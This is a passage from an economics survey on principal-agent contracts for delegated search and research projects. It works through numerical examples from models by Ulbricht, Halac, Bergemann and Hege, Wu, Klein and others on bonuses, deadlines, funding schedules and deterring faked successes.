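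Selling the search to the agent doesn't help the principal, even though the agent can afford it. At a price of 0.8, only an agent with the good source would buy. At 0.6, either type of agent would buy and search efficiently, but the principal would get 0.6 instead of 0.635.

A flat bonus keeps the reward for lying as small as possible, because pay that keeps rising above the target is always worth more to an agent with a better source. Suppose the principal instead offered agents with the poor source a debt contract with a threshold of 0.6. An agent that really had the poor source would break even, as before. But one with the good source could take the same contract and hold out for a prize above 0.8, which would earn it 0.2 instead of 0.15.

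In the two-source example, the principal could replace the menu with one schedule that pays 0.11 for prizes between 0.47 and 0.8 and 0.21 for anything better. Ulbricht proves that this doesn't work with a continuous range of sources. A single schedule would have to rise continuously to give each source its own stopping point, and this would restore the extra reward for lying. So the principal does better by having the agent choose a target and its bonus before searching.

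Estate agents usually earn a percentage of the price, which may be consistent with these results. Ulbricht suggests that a first conversation about the price range may serve the same purpose as the menu of contracts. Once client and agent have agreed on a range, the percentage is nearly a flat bonus for finding something suitable.

He also cites a study by Levitt and Syverson, who found that estate agents' own houses sold for 3.7 per cent more than their clients' and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. The gap was wider where houses varied more and owners knew less about what theirs would sell for, which fits his explanation. But a small percentage commission would make agents stop searching early even if their clients knew the market perfectly, as in the base case.

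A principal who cannot use payments can still get the agent to reveal what it knows. In *Delegated search with hidden information and no monetary transfers*, Bajoori and Wirtz (2022) start with a single rule for all agents, under which the acceptance threshold rises as the principal revises its view of the market. They show that the principal can do better by offering a menu of fixed thresholds, combined with a minimum number of offers the agent must collect.

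### Fees and finder's bonuses

Deadlines often have nothing to do with incentives. Most innovation professionals surveyed by Rahmani and Ramachandran (2021) said their projects "often" or "always" had strict deadlines. In *The When and How of Delegated Search*, Zorc, Tsetlin and colleagues (2025) work out how pay should change as such a deadline approaches. Their best contract pays a fixed fee per period, plus a bonus for a suitable candidate. Over time the range of suitable candidates widens and the bonus falls.

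The base case shows why, if the principal allows only four draws and loses any candidate it turns down.

| Draws left | Lowest acceptable prize | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.058 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.038 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.020 |

As the deadline nears, the principal has less to gain by holding out for a better result, so it accepts a wider range of results. Each draw is then more likely to succeed, so a smaller bonus covers the agent's cost. By contrast, the bonus for funded draws fell to stop the agent from waiting.

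The fixed fee replaces what the agent could have earned elsewhere. If the agent is risk-neutral, this contract achieves the first best. But the agent in the model is risk-averse, so it wants a premium when a demanding target makes the bonus unlikely. The appendix by Zorc and colleagues shows that the principal therefore never sets a higher standard than it would in the first best, and often sets a lower one. If success is rare enough, no bonus will get the agent to search, because beyond some point extra money adds almost nothing to its utility.

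Often the contract can't define a suitable candidate, and the principal accepts or refuses what the agent brings. Zorc and colleagues find that the principal should then start by paying a small bonus for every candidate, including those it refuses. Later it should pay a larger bonus, which also declines over time, but only for a candidate it accepts. Early on the principal is choosy, so an agent paid only for acceptances would have little chance of earning the bonus and would demand a high premium. Later most candidates are acceptable, and paying only for those spares the principal the cost of evaluating the rest. If evaluation were free, the principal would pay for every candidate throughout.

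Paying for every candidate works only if the agent can't invent them. The agent might also exaggerate a real candidate's value if the principal relies on its report instead of checking. The appendix shows that occasional random checks can keep the agent honest at very little cost, provided the principal can cut the pay of an agent it catches lying. Rarer checks require larger cuts, so limited liability restricts how much checking the principal can avoid.

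Zorc and colleagues also ask when the principal should search in house, assuming that the agent finds good candidates faster but costs more. Suppose in-house search costs 0.01 per period and finds a candidate half of the time, while an agent finds one every period at a total cost of 0.05 per period. With one period left, the agent is better, bringing the principal 0.45 on average instead of 0.24. With no time limit, in-house search is worth more, at 0.8 compared with 0.68 for the agent.

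Speed matters less to a principal with plenty of time, because it will turn down most candidates. If it must choose one method at the start, it should hire the agent when it has eight periods or fewer and search in house when it has more. If it can switch, it should search in house until three periods remain and then hire the agent.

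## Timing the bonus on a project that may be impossible

In research on a drug or an algorithm, the goal may be out of reach, and every failure makes that more likely. A recruiter searching a familiar labour market, by contrast, can expect each new candidate to be as promising as the last. Halac and colleagues give the example of Netflix hiring a firm to make its film recommendations 10 per cent more accurate. At the start, neither side knows whether the firm can do this in the time available. The firm knows better than Netflix how well suited it is to the task, and Netflix cannot see how hard the firm works.

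### When to give up

As in the first section's example of an uncertain project, only work on a good project can succeed. Let β be the current chance that the project is good, and λ the chance that an attempt succeeds if it is. After a failed attempt, Bayes' rule lowers the chance that the project is good to

β(1 − λ) / (1 − βλ)

Suppose both chances start at one half, as they did there, each attempt costs 1, and a success is worth 15 and ends the project.

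| Attempt | Chance that the project is good | Chance of success | Average value of the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 1/5 | 1/10 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1/9 | 1/18 | 0.83 |

The first best is to keep trying as long as an attempt is worth more than its cost, so here the agent should give up after three failures. The agent needs to consider only the next attempt, because a success ends the project and a failure makes further attempts less promising. The rule is therefore the same for patient and impatient people. In Manso's model, by contrast, a method that looks worse at first can be worth trying because the agent can repeat it if it works.

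As Halac and colleagues point out, a more able agent should sometimes give up sooner. Suppose the agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time on a good project. Its first attempt has a 40 per cent chance of success. After one failure the chance falls to 13 per cent, and after two it falls to 3 per cent, because failure by such an able agent is strong evidence that the project is bad. This agent should stop after two attempts. An agent who would succeed only 10 per cent of the time on a good project should not start at all.

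### Why covering the cost is not enough

Now suppose the principal cannot see whether the agent works, and the agent has no money, so its pay cannot be negative. The principal allows two attempts and pays a bonus for a success. Let δ be the discount factor, so a payment of 1 next period is worth δ today.

If the first attempt fails, the second has a one-in-six chance of success, so the bonus for succeeding in the second period must be 6 to cover the attempt's cost of 1. The first attempt has a one-in-four chance, so a bonus of 4 would cover its cost if it were the only attempt.

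But the agent can also shirk in the first period and work in the second. Having tried nothing, it still thinks the project has an even chance of being good, so it puts its chance of earning the bonus of 6 at one in four and expects 1.5 for work that costs 1. Shirking now is therefore worth 0.5 next period, or 0.5δ today. An agent that works and fails expects no profit from trying again, because its expected bonus only just covers the cost. The first attempt must therefore have an expected profit of 0.5δ, which requires a first-period bonus of 4 + 2δ.

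The expected profit of 0.5δ is the agent's rent. It exists because an agent who shirks stays more optimistic than the principal.

If the agent is perfectly patient (δ = 1), the bonus is 6 in both periods. A less patient agent values later profit less, so a smaller first-period bonus is enough.

### Longer projects cost more to motivate

The problem gets worse with each attempt the principal allows. A third attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success and needs a bonus of 10. A patient agent doesn't mind when it makes its attempts, so it would put off working if the bonus were 10 only for the third. The principal therefore has to offer 10 from the start.

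| Attempts allowed | Bonus | Chance of success | Total surplus | Agent's rent | Principal's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 25% | 2.75 | 0 | 2.75 |
| 2 | 6 | 37.5% | 3.88 | 0.50 | 3.38 |
| 3 | 10 | 43.8% | 4.19 | 2.00 | 2.19 |

The third attempt is worth making, since it adds 0.31 to total surplus. But it also adds 1.50 to the agent's rent, mostly by making the first two attempts more expensive. A principal who can commit to a limit therefore allows only two attempts.

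### When the agent holds the principal's money

In many research projects, the investor funds each attempt with cash that the researcher could spend on something else. Bergemann and Hege (1997), in *Venture Capital Financing, Moral Hazard, and Learning*, study an entrepreneur with no wealth who can divert the investor's money. They divide what the entrepreneur must receive for a success into three parts, which are easy to see in the two-period example.

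Let the investor advance 1 for each attempt. The second-period bonus is still 6, which gives the agent as much on average as pocketing the advance. The first-period bonus is now 4 + δ + 2δ:

- The 4 makes up for the advance the agent could pocket today.
- The first δ makes up for the next advance, which the agent loses if it succeeds now.
- The 2δ makes up for the optimism that the agent would keep by not trying, as before.

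With a patient agent, the bonuses are 7 and then 6. If the investor funds a third attempt, they become 12, 11 and 10. The bonuses fall over time because an early success ends the flow of advances, as it did with funded draws in the previous section. If δ is below two-thirds, the first bonus in the two-attempt contract is smaller than the second. Bergemann and Hege find that the entrepreneur's share can rise at first but always falls towards the end. They connect this with evidence that founders' stakes shrink from one financing round to the next.

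The agent must expect at least 2.5 from a two-attempt contract and 5 from a three-attempt contract. Three attempts create a surplus of only 4.19, so no investor can fund them and break even. Bergemann and Hege assume that investors compete and that the entrepreneur keeps whatever surplus is left. Even then, the project can end too early, because its entire value is not enough to keep the entrepreneur honest for longer.

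Financing the project one period at a time can make it end even sooner. Each attempt must then be worth at least 2 in expectation, to repay the investor's 1 and give the entrepreneur the 1 it could divert. Suppose a success is worth 11.5 instead of 15. The second attempt is then worth 1.92, so an investor who must break even on each attempt will not fund it. Under a long-term contract, the investor can take 4.5 from a first-period success and 5.5 from a second-period one. The investor then expects to gain 0.125 on the first attempt and lose 0.083 on the second, and more than breaks even overall.

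If the company's assets can be sold when the project closes, Bergemann and Hege would give the proceeds to the investor, because an entrepreneur who shared in them would have another reason to let the project fail. They use this to explain why convertible securities are common in venture capital. These securities can give the investor a prior claim on what is left after a failure and a share of the value after a success.

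### When the principal cannot promise to stop

The two-attempt limit in the earlier example depends on a promise that the principal would later like to break. After two failures, a third attempt with a bonus of 10 would bring the principal 0.5 on average. An agent who expects this third attempt will not work for a bonus of 6 in the first two periods. The principal then has to offer 10 from the start, and its average payoff falls from 3.38 to 2.19.

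The more future funding an agent can expect after a failure, the more the principal must pay it to work now, because success would end that funding. Hörner and Samuelson (2013) call this a dynamic agency cost in *Incentives for Experimenting Agents*.

Bergemann and Hege (2001), in *The Financing of Innovation*, show how severe this can be when the investor supplies the money and cannot commit to any future decision. Suppose funding costs 1 a year, and a good project succeeds at a rate of 0.5 a year while the investor funds it. A success is worth 15, and the interest rate is 5 per cent. Even if everyone knows the project is good, the investor cannot fund it at the full rate, because an entrepreneur who could count on 1 a year forever would have an income worth 20 and would never finish a project worth 15.

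The investor has to release the money more slowly to make postponing success less attractive. How the funding changes over time depends on whether the investor can see how the entrepreneur uses it. The table shows the funding rates implied by Bergemann and Hege's equations, as a share of the full rate.

| Chance that the project is good | Investor sees how the money is used | Investor cannot see it |
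|---|---|---|
| 100% | 55% | 55% |
| 90% | 41% | 59% |
| 60% | 14% | 100% |
| Below 27% | 0 | 0 |

An investor who sees the entrepreneur divert the money knows that the project is as promising as before, and so has good reason to fund it again. The entrepreneur can repeat this indefinitely. As the project loses value, the investor can keep diversion from paying better than work only by cutting the funding, eventually to almost nothing.

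An investor who cannot see the diversion becomes more pessimistic as time passes without success, and eventually stops funding the project. This limits how long the entrepreneur can live off the project, so in this example funding can speed up as the end approaches. For less valuable projects, the 2001 paper finds that funding slows down in this case too. In both columns, funding ends when the chance that the project is good falls to 27 per cent, although the project is worth continuing until that chance falls to 13 per cent.

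The 2001 paper concludes that the project is always worth more if the investor cannot see how the entrepreneur uses the money. The abstract of the published version, *The Financing of Innovation* (2005), more cautiously describes a trade-off. An investor who watches closely avoids having to pay for the entrepreneur's private information, but cannot commit to stopping the funding.

In these equilibria, each side's behaviour depends only on its current beliefs about the project. Hörner and Samuelson find that the principal can do better if behaviour can also depend on past events. In their model's efficient equilibria, the agent works as much as possible at first, and then both sides switch to the worst equilibrium. The early attempts are the most valuable because the project still looks promising, and the prospect of the switch leaves the agent little to gain by delaying. The switch works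 much like a deadline, but the principal has no reason to extend it once both sides expect the relationship to go badly.

### Agents who know their own ability

Halac and colleagues return to a principal who can commit to a long-term contract. They also let the agent pay the principal, which removes limited liability, but only the agent knows its ability, meaning its chance of succeeding on a good project. They prove that the principal can still achieve the first best, and keep the whole surplus, if it observes either the agent's ability or its work.

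Suppose there is no discounting and each attempt at a good project succeeds 50 per cent of the time for a low-ability agent and 80 per cent of the time for a high-ability agent. If a success is worth 15, the low-ability agent should make up to three attempts and the high-ability agent up to two.

If the principal knows the agent's ability, it can sell the project to the agent. The agent pays a fee at the start equal to the expected surplus, which is 4.19 for the low-ability agent and 5.6 for the high-ability one, and receives the full 15 for a success. If the principal can see the agent's work but not its ability, it can pay 1 for each attempt and nothing for success. This removes the agent's reason to lie about its ability, as paying for each draw did in Ulbricht's model.

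Neither method works if the agent's attempts and ability are both hidden. The principal cannot pay for attempts it doesn't see, and if it charges a lower fee to agents who say they have low ability, a high-ability agent will say so too. Under the low-ability contract, a high-ability agent can always do at least as well as a low-ability one. By working only five-eighths of the time, it would have the same chances of success as a low-ability agent who always worked, with less work.

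The principal can make this lie less profitable by giving the low-ability agent fewer attempts. With three attempts, that agent needs a bonus of 10 and pays a fee of 2. A high-ability agent who took this contract would make two attempts and gain 1.2. With two attempts, the bonus is 6 and the fee is 0.5, and a high-ability agent who took the contract would make one attempt and gain 0.9. The principal must leave an honest high-ability agent as much as that agent could gain by lying.

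The third attempt by a low-ability agent therefore adds 0.31 to the surplus from that agent but also 0.3 to the rent of a high-ability one. If 60 per cent of agents have high ability, the principal does better without it. It can then offer these two contracts:

| | For low ability | For high ability |
|---|---|---|
| Fee paid by the agent | 0.5 | 4.7 |
| Bonus for success | 6 | 15 |
| Attempts allowed | 2 | 2 |
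| Attempts in the first best | 3 | 2 |
| Agent's expected gain | 0 | 0.9 |

A low-ability agent will not pretend to have high ability, because the larger fee would leave it with an expected loss of about 0.8. Halac and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. The high-ability agent always makes the first-best number of attempts, and the low-ability agent never makes more than that and usually makes fewer. Ulbricht found a similar distortion in search from a source of unknown quality.

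A larger share of high-ability agents can lead to fewer successes. If half of the agents have high ability, the principal barely gains from allowing a third attempt, and 45.9 per cent of projects succeed. If the share rises to 60 per cent, the principal cuts the third attempt and the success rate falls to 43.8 per cent. A low rate of innovation therefore doesn't prove that the researchers are worse.

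The distortion also depends on doubt about whether the project is good. If both sides know it is good and the agent has a long time to complete it, Halac and colleagues find that the principal either does not hire the low-ability agent or lets it work as long as in the first best. An attempt by the low-ability agent is then worth as much late in the project as at the start. Cutting the last attempts would save little rent, because a high-ability agent would almost certainly have succeeded by then.

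### Rising bonuses and equivalent penalties

With discounting, the bonuses for the low-ability agent rise over time. Halac and colleagues show that each bonus is a weighted average of the amount that would just cover the cost of the current attempt and the next period's bonus, with weight δ on the latter. In the two-attempt example, the first bonus is 4(1 − δ) + 6δ, or 4 + 2δ. If δ is 0.9, the two bonuses are 5.8 and 6. With three attempts, they are 9.0, 9.6 and 10.

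A later success earns a larger bonus because by then the agent is more pessimistic and needs more encouragement. The increase is small enough that an agent who succeeds early gains nothing by hiding the result until the bonus rises. Halac and colleagues derive this formula for cases in which the high-ability agent should keep trying longer than the low-ability one. In the opposite case, they could solve the problem fully only by assuming no discounting.

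The principal can achieve the same result with penalties. Under the low-ability contract in the table, the agent gains 5.5 if it succeeds and loses 0.5 if it fails twice. The principal could instead pay 5.5 at the start and demand 6 back after the second failure. With a discount factor of 0.9, the equivalent penalties are 0.4 after the first failure and 6 after the second.

Publishing contracts often take this second form. The author receives an advance, which the publisher can reclaim if the author doesn't deliver an acceptable manuscript on time. Contract farming is closer to the first form. A company sells seed to a farmer and promises to buy the crop at prices fixed in advance for each date.

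The two forms are equivalent only if the agent cannot leave. After a first failure, an agent with a penalty contract faces a probable payment of 6 and would quit if it could, whereas an agent with a bonus contract has already paid its fee and loses nothing by continuing.

Both forms also require the agent to pay when the project fails. Halac and colleagues examine a version in which the agent cannot pay anything. Both kinds of agent then earn a rent, and the principal usually stops both too early.

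### Paying after failure to sort agents by optimism

In all of these contracts, an agent who fails gets nothing or has to pay. Khalil and colleagues find a reason to reward failure when the agent has more work to do afterwards. In their model, the agent first runs tests to learn whether a product is cheap to make, then makes it regardless of the results. A test can succeed only if the true cost is low. Some agents start out more optimistic than others, and the principal doesn't know which kind it has hired.

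The production stage gives the agent a second reason to shirk. Suppose the product costs either 10 or 15 to make, with equal chance, and a test that costs 1 detects a low cost half of the time. After two failed tests, the expected production cost is 14, and the principal must pay at least that much to get the product made. An agent who secretly skipped one test expects a cost of 13.3 and keeps the difference. To prevent this, the principal must raise the reward for a successful test from 6 to 10.

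If hidden effort is the only problem, the principal can avoid the extra payment by hiring one agent to test and another to produce. Khalil and colleagues give the example of drug companies that outsource clinical trials to separate research organisations. If the agent's private optimism is the bigger problem, using one agent for both jobs can be better, because the principal can time the rent it already has to pay for honesty so that the same money also rewards effort. Khalil and colleagues suggest this is why the surgeon who makes the diagnosis usually performs the operation.

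Now suppose the tests are accurate, each detecting a low cost 90 per cent of the time. An optimist puts the chance of a low cost at 80 per cent and a pessimist at 40 per cent. Each has a reason to imitate the other. An optimist who claims to be a pessimist gets a higher payment for production after failed tests, because the principal started out thinking a low cost was less likely. A pessimist who claims to be an optimist can skip both tests and report two failures. The principal then believes the cost is almost certainly high and pays 14.8, while the pessimist still expects a cost of 13.

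The principal must therefore leave the pessimist a rent for telling the truth, without making the pessimist's contract too attractive to optimists. A payment after failure helps because pessimists fail more often than optimists, 60 per cent of the time compared with 21 per cent after two honest tests.

| How the pessimist receives an average of 1 | Average value to an optimist who takes the same contract |
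|---|---|
| Only after success | 2.0 |
| The same amount after success or failure | 1.0 |
| Only after failure | 0.34 |

The principal usually can't pay the whole rent after failure, since the agent would then have less reason to work. It must also raise the reward for success, which is always larger than the payment after failure. But even if both payments rise by the same amount, the pessimist's contract is only half as attractive to an optimist as it would be if the principal paid the rent only after success.

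This reason for rewarding failure differs from Manso's, which was to get the agent to choose a riskier method. Here there is only one project, and the principal never rewards an optimist for failing. Rewarding failure works only if the tests are accurate. If each test detected a low cost only 10 per cent of the time, optimists would fail 85 per cent of the time and pessimists 92 per cent, so a payment after failure would hardly distinguish them.

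The principal can also sort agents by changing the number of tests. The production costs that the optimist and the pessimist expect still differ by 1.1 after one failed test, but by only 0.16 after two. The principal can therefore benefit from having the pessimist run more tests than the first-best number, because an optimist who imitates the pessimist then gains less from production. The optimist runs fewer tests than the first-best number, which leaves a pessimist who imitates the optimist fewer tests to skip.

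## Getting the agent to try more approaches

A hard-working agent can still explore too little by sticking with old approaches when it should be thinking of new ones. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) studies an agent that is always willing to work but incurs a cost for each new approach.

The agent is trying to solve a single problem. Each approach it creates has a fixed cost, such as the mental effort of having the idea. An approach is either valid or flawed, and only a valid one can succeed. The problem is either easy or hard, and a valid approach succeeds faster on an easy problem. The agent divides its time among the approaches it has created, and sees only whether it has succeeded yet. All approaches look equally promising at first, as when a drug company screens thousands of compounds against the same disease target.

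### Why failure is ambiguous

A failure may mean that the approach is flawed or that the problem is hard. Suppose the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and half of all approaches are valid. A valid approach succeeds on 80 per cent of attempts if the problem is easy and 20 per cent if it is hard. The table shows what the agent should believe after trying one approach once, and then a second approach once.

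| Chance that | At the start | After Approach 1 fails | After Approach 2 also fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem is easy | 50% | 40% | 31% |
| Approach 1 is valid | 50% | 33% | 36% |
| Another attempt with Approach 1 would succeed | 25% | 10.7% | 10.3% |
| A first attempt with a new approach would succeed | 25% | 22% | 19.2% |

Each failure lowers the chance of success for every approach, including those the agent has not yet created. But the failure of Approach 2 also makes Approach 1 more likely to be valid, because it gives the agent more reason to attribute the first failure to the problem being hard. Approach 1 therefore loses less of its chance of success than a new approach does.

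This can lead the agent to return to an approach it had abandoned. Suppose success is worth 100, a new approach costs 10, and the agent looks only one attempt ahead. After the first failure, a new approach is worth 12 net of its cost and retrying Approach 1 is worth 10.7, so the agent switches. After the second failure, a new approach is worth only 9.2 and an old one is worth 10.3, so the agent goes back to an old one.

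An agent that knew how hard the problem was would never return to an approach it had dropped. It would learn nothing about other approaches from a failure, so a new approach would always be worth the same. The agent would work on each approach for the same length of time, then drop it and create the next.

Wu solves the problem for a fully forward-looking agent. When difficulty is unknown, the best plan alternates between working on a new approach alone and dividing time equally among all existing approaches. In one of Wu's examples, the agent works on the first approach for 1.06 units of time and on the second for the same amount, then spends 0.13 units on both together before creating a third. With every round, the agent puts more work into each approach before creating another.

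If a hard problem is just slower to solve, the agent never permanently stops creating approaches, even if it would not have started a problem it knew to be hard. In the example above, the probability that the problem is easy falls to 39 per cent after two failures with the same approach, but is back up to 47 per cent after ten. This is because the approach is almost certainly flawed by then, and failures with a flawed approach are not evidence that the problem is hard. If a hard problem is impossible to solve, the agent's pessimism is permanent. The probability that the problem is easy falls to a third after the agent exhausts one approach and to a fifth after it exhausts two, and eventually new approaches are not worth their cost.

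### What a larger share buys

Now suppose an investor offers the agent a share of the value of success. The investor can't see which approaches the agent works on or how many it has created. The agent itself pays for new approaches, and its pay can't be negative, so the investor can't sell the problem to the agent.

To analyse contracts, Wu lets the agent add approaches continuously. The search then has a breadth, the number of approaches the agent has created, and a depth, the amount of work each has received. A drug researcher, for example, chooses between screening more families of compounds (breadth) and refining the ones already found (depth).

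Suppose a batch of compounds costs the agent 20 to create and contains one valid compound on average, though it may contain none or several. The agent can also create part of a batch. Working on a batch for a year gives a 63 per cent chance of finding any given valid compound in it, and working for two years gives an 86 per cent chance. Success is worth 100, the interest rate is 10 per cent, and for now everyone knows how hard the problem is. Wu's equations give these results for a constant share.

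| Agent's share | Years of work per batch | Average years to success | Principal's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.8 | 2.1 | 0 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.7 | 39.2 |
| 25% | 4.2 | 4.3 | 52.6 |
| 22% | 5.1 | 5.2 | 51.5 |
| 20% | No search | – | 0 |

The first row shows the first best, since an agent who keeps everything searches as an owner would. With any smaller share, the agent bears the full cost of a new batch but receives only part of the benefit, so it creates fewer batches and works on each for longer. Raising the agent's share brings success sooner but leaves the principal a smaller share. The best constant share here is about 25 per cent, and the agent then creates batches less than half as often as an owner would.

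Whether a larger share broadens the search depends on whether a new approach takes time or carries a fixed cost. In Sadler's (2021) *Dead ends*, a new idea takes time, and larger rewards make the agent spend longer on each idea and pursue worse ones. A larger reward increases the agent's loss from delay, whereas it makes the fixed cost in Wu's model smaller by comparison. Sadler offers this as an explanation for evidence that people and firms are sometimes more innovative under weak incentives. So before deciding to pay more, a principal needs to know whether the agent is short of time or reluctant to bear the cost of new ideas.

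### Why the share should fall over time

A principal who can commit to a schedule does better if the agent's share declines as time passes without success. The table compares the declining share implied by Wu's equations with the best constant share.

| Years without success | Declining share | Batches created under it | Batches created under a constant 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 0 | 0 |
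| 5 | 24% | 1.35 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 22% | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 25 | 20% | 4.2 | 6.0 |

An agent whose share is falling has an extra reason to succeed soon, and the way to succeed sooner is to create more approaches now. At any date, the agent's search is as broad as it would be under a constant share equal to

current share + (yearly fall in the share / interest rate)

The declining share starts at 27 per cent and initially falls by about 0.9 percentage points a year. Dividing 0.9 by the interest rate of 0.1 gives 9, and adding this to 27 gives 36, so the agent at first searches as broadly as it would with a constant share of 36 per cent.

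The principal wants this extra breadth early because an approach created in the first year can succeed in any later year, which raises the chance of success for the rest of the search. In exchange, the search is narrower after about year nine, but by then 88 per cent of searches have succeeded. The declining share raises the principal's average from 52.6 to about 53.8.

The gain depends on commitment. Wu finds an equilibrium without commitment in which the principal offers the same share at every date, again 25 per cent in this example.

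Wu's bonuses fall over time, as they did when the agent held the principal's money, but those bonuses were meant to stop the agent from delaying success. In Wu's model, both sides want success as soon as possible and disagree only about how to pursue it. Manso's schedule pays nothing for an early success because a known method is more likely to produce one, whereas Wu's agent has no known method and is more likely to succeed early by searching broadly.

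### When growing pessimism raises the share

If the difficulty is unknown, each failure makes the agent less willing to bear the cost of trying new approaches. The principal does not bear that cost, so it still wants the agent to explore and may offer the agent a larger share to continue.

Wu isolates this effect by studying an agent who has only one approach, which is known to be valid, and who chooses how hard to work on it. Wu proves that in this version the share never falls while the agent is working. This pattern resembles the rising bonuses that deter shirking on a project that may be impossible.

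When the agent also chooses how many approaches to try, the two effects work against each other. Promising a larger share later gives the agent a reason to put off exploring, so the principal has to compensate with a higher share throughout.

The case for a rising share is strongest when a hard problem is impossible. In one of Wu's examples, the problem has a 30 per cent chance of being impossible and a batch contains 0.9 valid approaches on average. After two units of time without success, an agent should put the chance that the problem is impossible at 51 per cent if it has created one batch and 70 per cent if it has created two. Broad exploration thus makes the agent pessimistic sooner. The best schedule in this example pays a larger share for later successes.

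The share can also change direction more than once. In one of Wu's examples, the problem has only a 5 per cent chance of being hard, but a hard problem takes 60 times as long to solve with a valid approach. The share first falls, much as it would if the problem were certainly easy. As failures accumulate, the principal raises it to offset the agent's pessimism. Later it falls again, towards a third of the value of success, which is the smallest share at which new approaches could ever be worth their cost. Wu proves that the share always approaches this minimum eventually if a hard problem can still be solved and a best contract of the kind Wu considers exists.

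### What the model leaves out

The most important omission is shirking. Work on existing approaches costs Wu's agent nothing, so the agent never wants to stop. In the batch example, an agent with a constant 25 per cent share would refuse to search if a year's work cost it more than about 1.25, or roughly one-eightieth of the value of success. Under the declining share, even a small cost of work would eventually make the agent quit, because its expected gain from continuing shrinks towards zero. A principal who must also prevent shirking may therefore need to give the agent a larger share later, even if the difficulty is known.

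The results on changing shares also cover only contracts under which the agent keeps adding approaches while deepening the old ones. They exclude deadlines, which Wu considers plausible. A deadline might create time pressure more cheaply than a gradually falling share, but Wu leaves the general problem open.

Wu also assumes that approaches look identical in advance. If some look better than others, the agent tries the best ones first. It may later return to them even when it knows how hard the problem is, because the approaches it has yet to create are less promising, so returning to an old approach doesn't prove that the agent is unsure of the difficulty. Contracts for this case are harder to work out because the principal must track the whole range of approaches instead of just their number and average depth.

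## Hidden findings, faked successes and false positives

Wu's investor never learns which approaches the agent tried, but can be sure that a success is real. In other settings, the agent may be able to fake a success, or may hide good news because reporting it would reduce its pay. Sometimes even the agent cannot tell whether a positive result is true. Payment can solve some of these problems, though one solution is to pay nothing for the only success the principal wants.

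### Learning from what earlier agents chose

In a single search where the principal knows only one project, paying according to which project produced the prize gains the principal nothing in the worst case. Seeing what the agent chose becomes useful when the principal will hire again. Liu (2022), in *Robust Contracts with Exploration*, studies a principal who hires a series of agents, one per period, such as gig workers with similar training. As in Carroll's model, each agent can choose only once, and the principal judges contracts by the worst case. After each period, the principal observes the chosen project, including its cost and the odds of each prize, and can use this information to design the next agent's contract.

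How much the principal learns depends on how the agents' projects are related. Take Project A again, which costs 20 and yields 100 or 0 with equal chance. If one agent's other projects are unrelated to the next agent's, the principal learns nothing useful by watching, so it should offer Carroll's 63 per cent share every time, which guarantees it 6.75 per period.

Now suppose that later agents have all of the earlier agents' projects and perhaps some new ones, so the principal knows that any project it has seen will be available to every later agent. The principal's best guarantee for a single period is then the largest value of Carroll's formula, (√average prize − √cost)², among the projects it knows. If the first agent chooses a project that costs 15 and yields 60 on average, the principal can offer the second agent a 50 per cent share and raise its guarantee for that period from 6.75 to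 15.

The prospect of learning also changes the first contract. An agent with a larger share loses more by giving up output, so it will choose a less productive project than A only if that project is much cheaper, which makes the project worth knowing about for the principal. With two equally important periods, Liu's equations give a best first share of about 68 per cent and a total guarantee of 18.2, compared with 13.5 if the principal could learn nothing.

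If all the agents have the same projects, the principal also learns from what an agent did not choose. Suppose the first agent has a 63 per cent share and chooses A. The principal already knew about A, but it can now rule out every project that would have earned the agent more under that contract. If it offers the same contract again, A is still a best choice for the next agent, and the principal can expect 18.4 on average instead of a guarantee of 6.75. Here the principal should start by offering the agent a smaller share than it would in a single period, because a contract that leaves the principal more is worth more when the principal can use it twice.

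The best first contract is linear in all three cases. If agents gain projects and never lose them, Liu proves that linear contracts remain best whatever the principal did before. If the projects never change, a principal who has already used a nonlinear contract may do best to repeat it, or to adapt it by giving the agent an extra share of what is left.

Liu assumes that the principal can observe a project's cost and odds, and acknowledges that this is a strong assumption. One interpretation is that each period is long enough for the principal to learn the odds by watching the agent repeat the same work. Each agent also works for only one period, so it has no reason to hide a good project for fear that the principal will later cut its share.

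### Successes that the agent can fake

Klein (2016), in *The importance of being honest*, considers a principal who wants to know whether a hypothesis is true. The agent secretly divides its time between honest tests, a known method of producing fake successes, and shirking. Honest tests sometimes succeed if the hypothesis is true and never succeed if it is false. The principal sees when each success occurs but can never tell whether it is genuine, and only the first genuine success has value.

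Klein finds that payment can keep the agent honest only if honest work on a true hypothesis produces successes faster than faking does.

Suppose first that it doesn't. An agent who fakes full time produces one success a year on average, while honest work would produce 0.8 a year if the hypothesis were true. The hypothesis has an even chance of being true, so an honest agent initially expects 0.4 successes a year. A cheat can match this by faking 40 per cent of the time and shirking otherwise. As time passes without a success, an honest agent becomes less hopeful, so the cheat fakes less and less. After a first success, an honest agent would know that the hypothesis is true and would succeed 0.8 times a year, so the cheat fakes 80 per cent of the time.

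The cheat's record of successes then has the same probability distribution as an honest agent's. Any contract based on that record pays both the same on average, but the cheat also gets to shirk, so no such contract can make honesty the better choice.

Suppose that honest work on a true hypothesis produces two successes a year, while faking still produces one. After a period without success, the agent puts the chance that the hypothesis is true at 30 per cent, so it expects only 0.6 successes a year from honest work. A bonus for the first success would then encourage it to fake one.

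The principal can instead pay nothing for the first success and a large bonus if two more follow soon afterwards. An agent whose first success was genuine knows that the hypothesis is true, whereas one who faked it still puts the chance at 30 per cent. Over a short period, honest work on a true hypothesis is about four times as likely as faking to produce two successes. An agent who faked the first success would therefore do better to start working honestly, because its chance of the bonus would be about 1.2 times (30 per cent of four) what it would be from more faking. That chance is still only 30 per cent of the honest agent's.

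Let W be what an agent expects to earn after a genuine first success. Before that success, honest work brings in 0.3 × 2 × W, or 0.6W a year. Faking produces one success a year, worth only 0.3W to the agent. The agent's doubts about the hypothesis reduce both amounts by the same proportion, so only the two success rates matter. Honesty is therefore possible even when the agent expects faking to produce a success sooner.

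If the agent is more pessimistic, the test must require more successes. With a 10 per cent chance that the hypothesis is true, two further successes would no longer be enough, because 10 per cent of four is less than one. Four further successes would be enough. The time allowed for them also has to be short. Otherwise an agent who faked the first success could work honestly for a while and then shirk once it lost hope, which would make faking more attractive.

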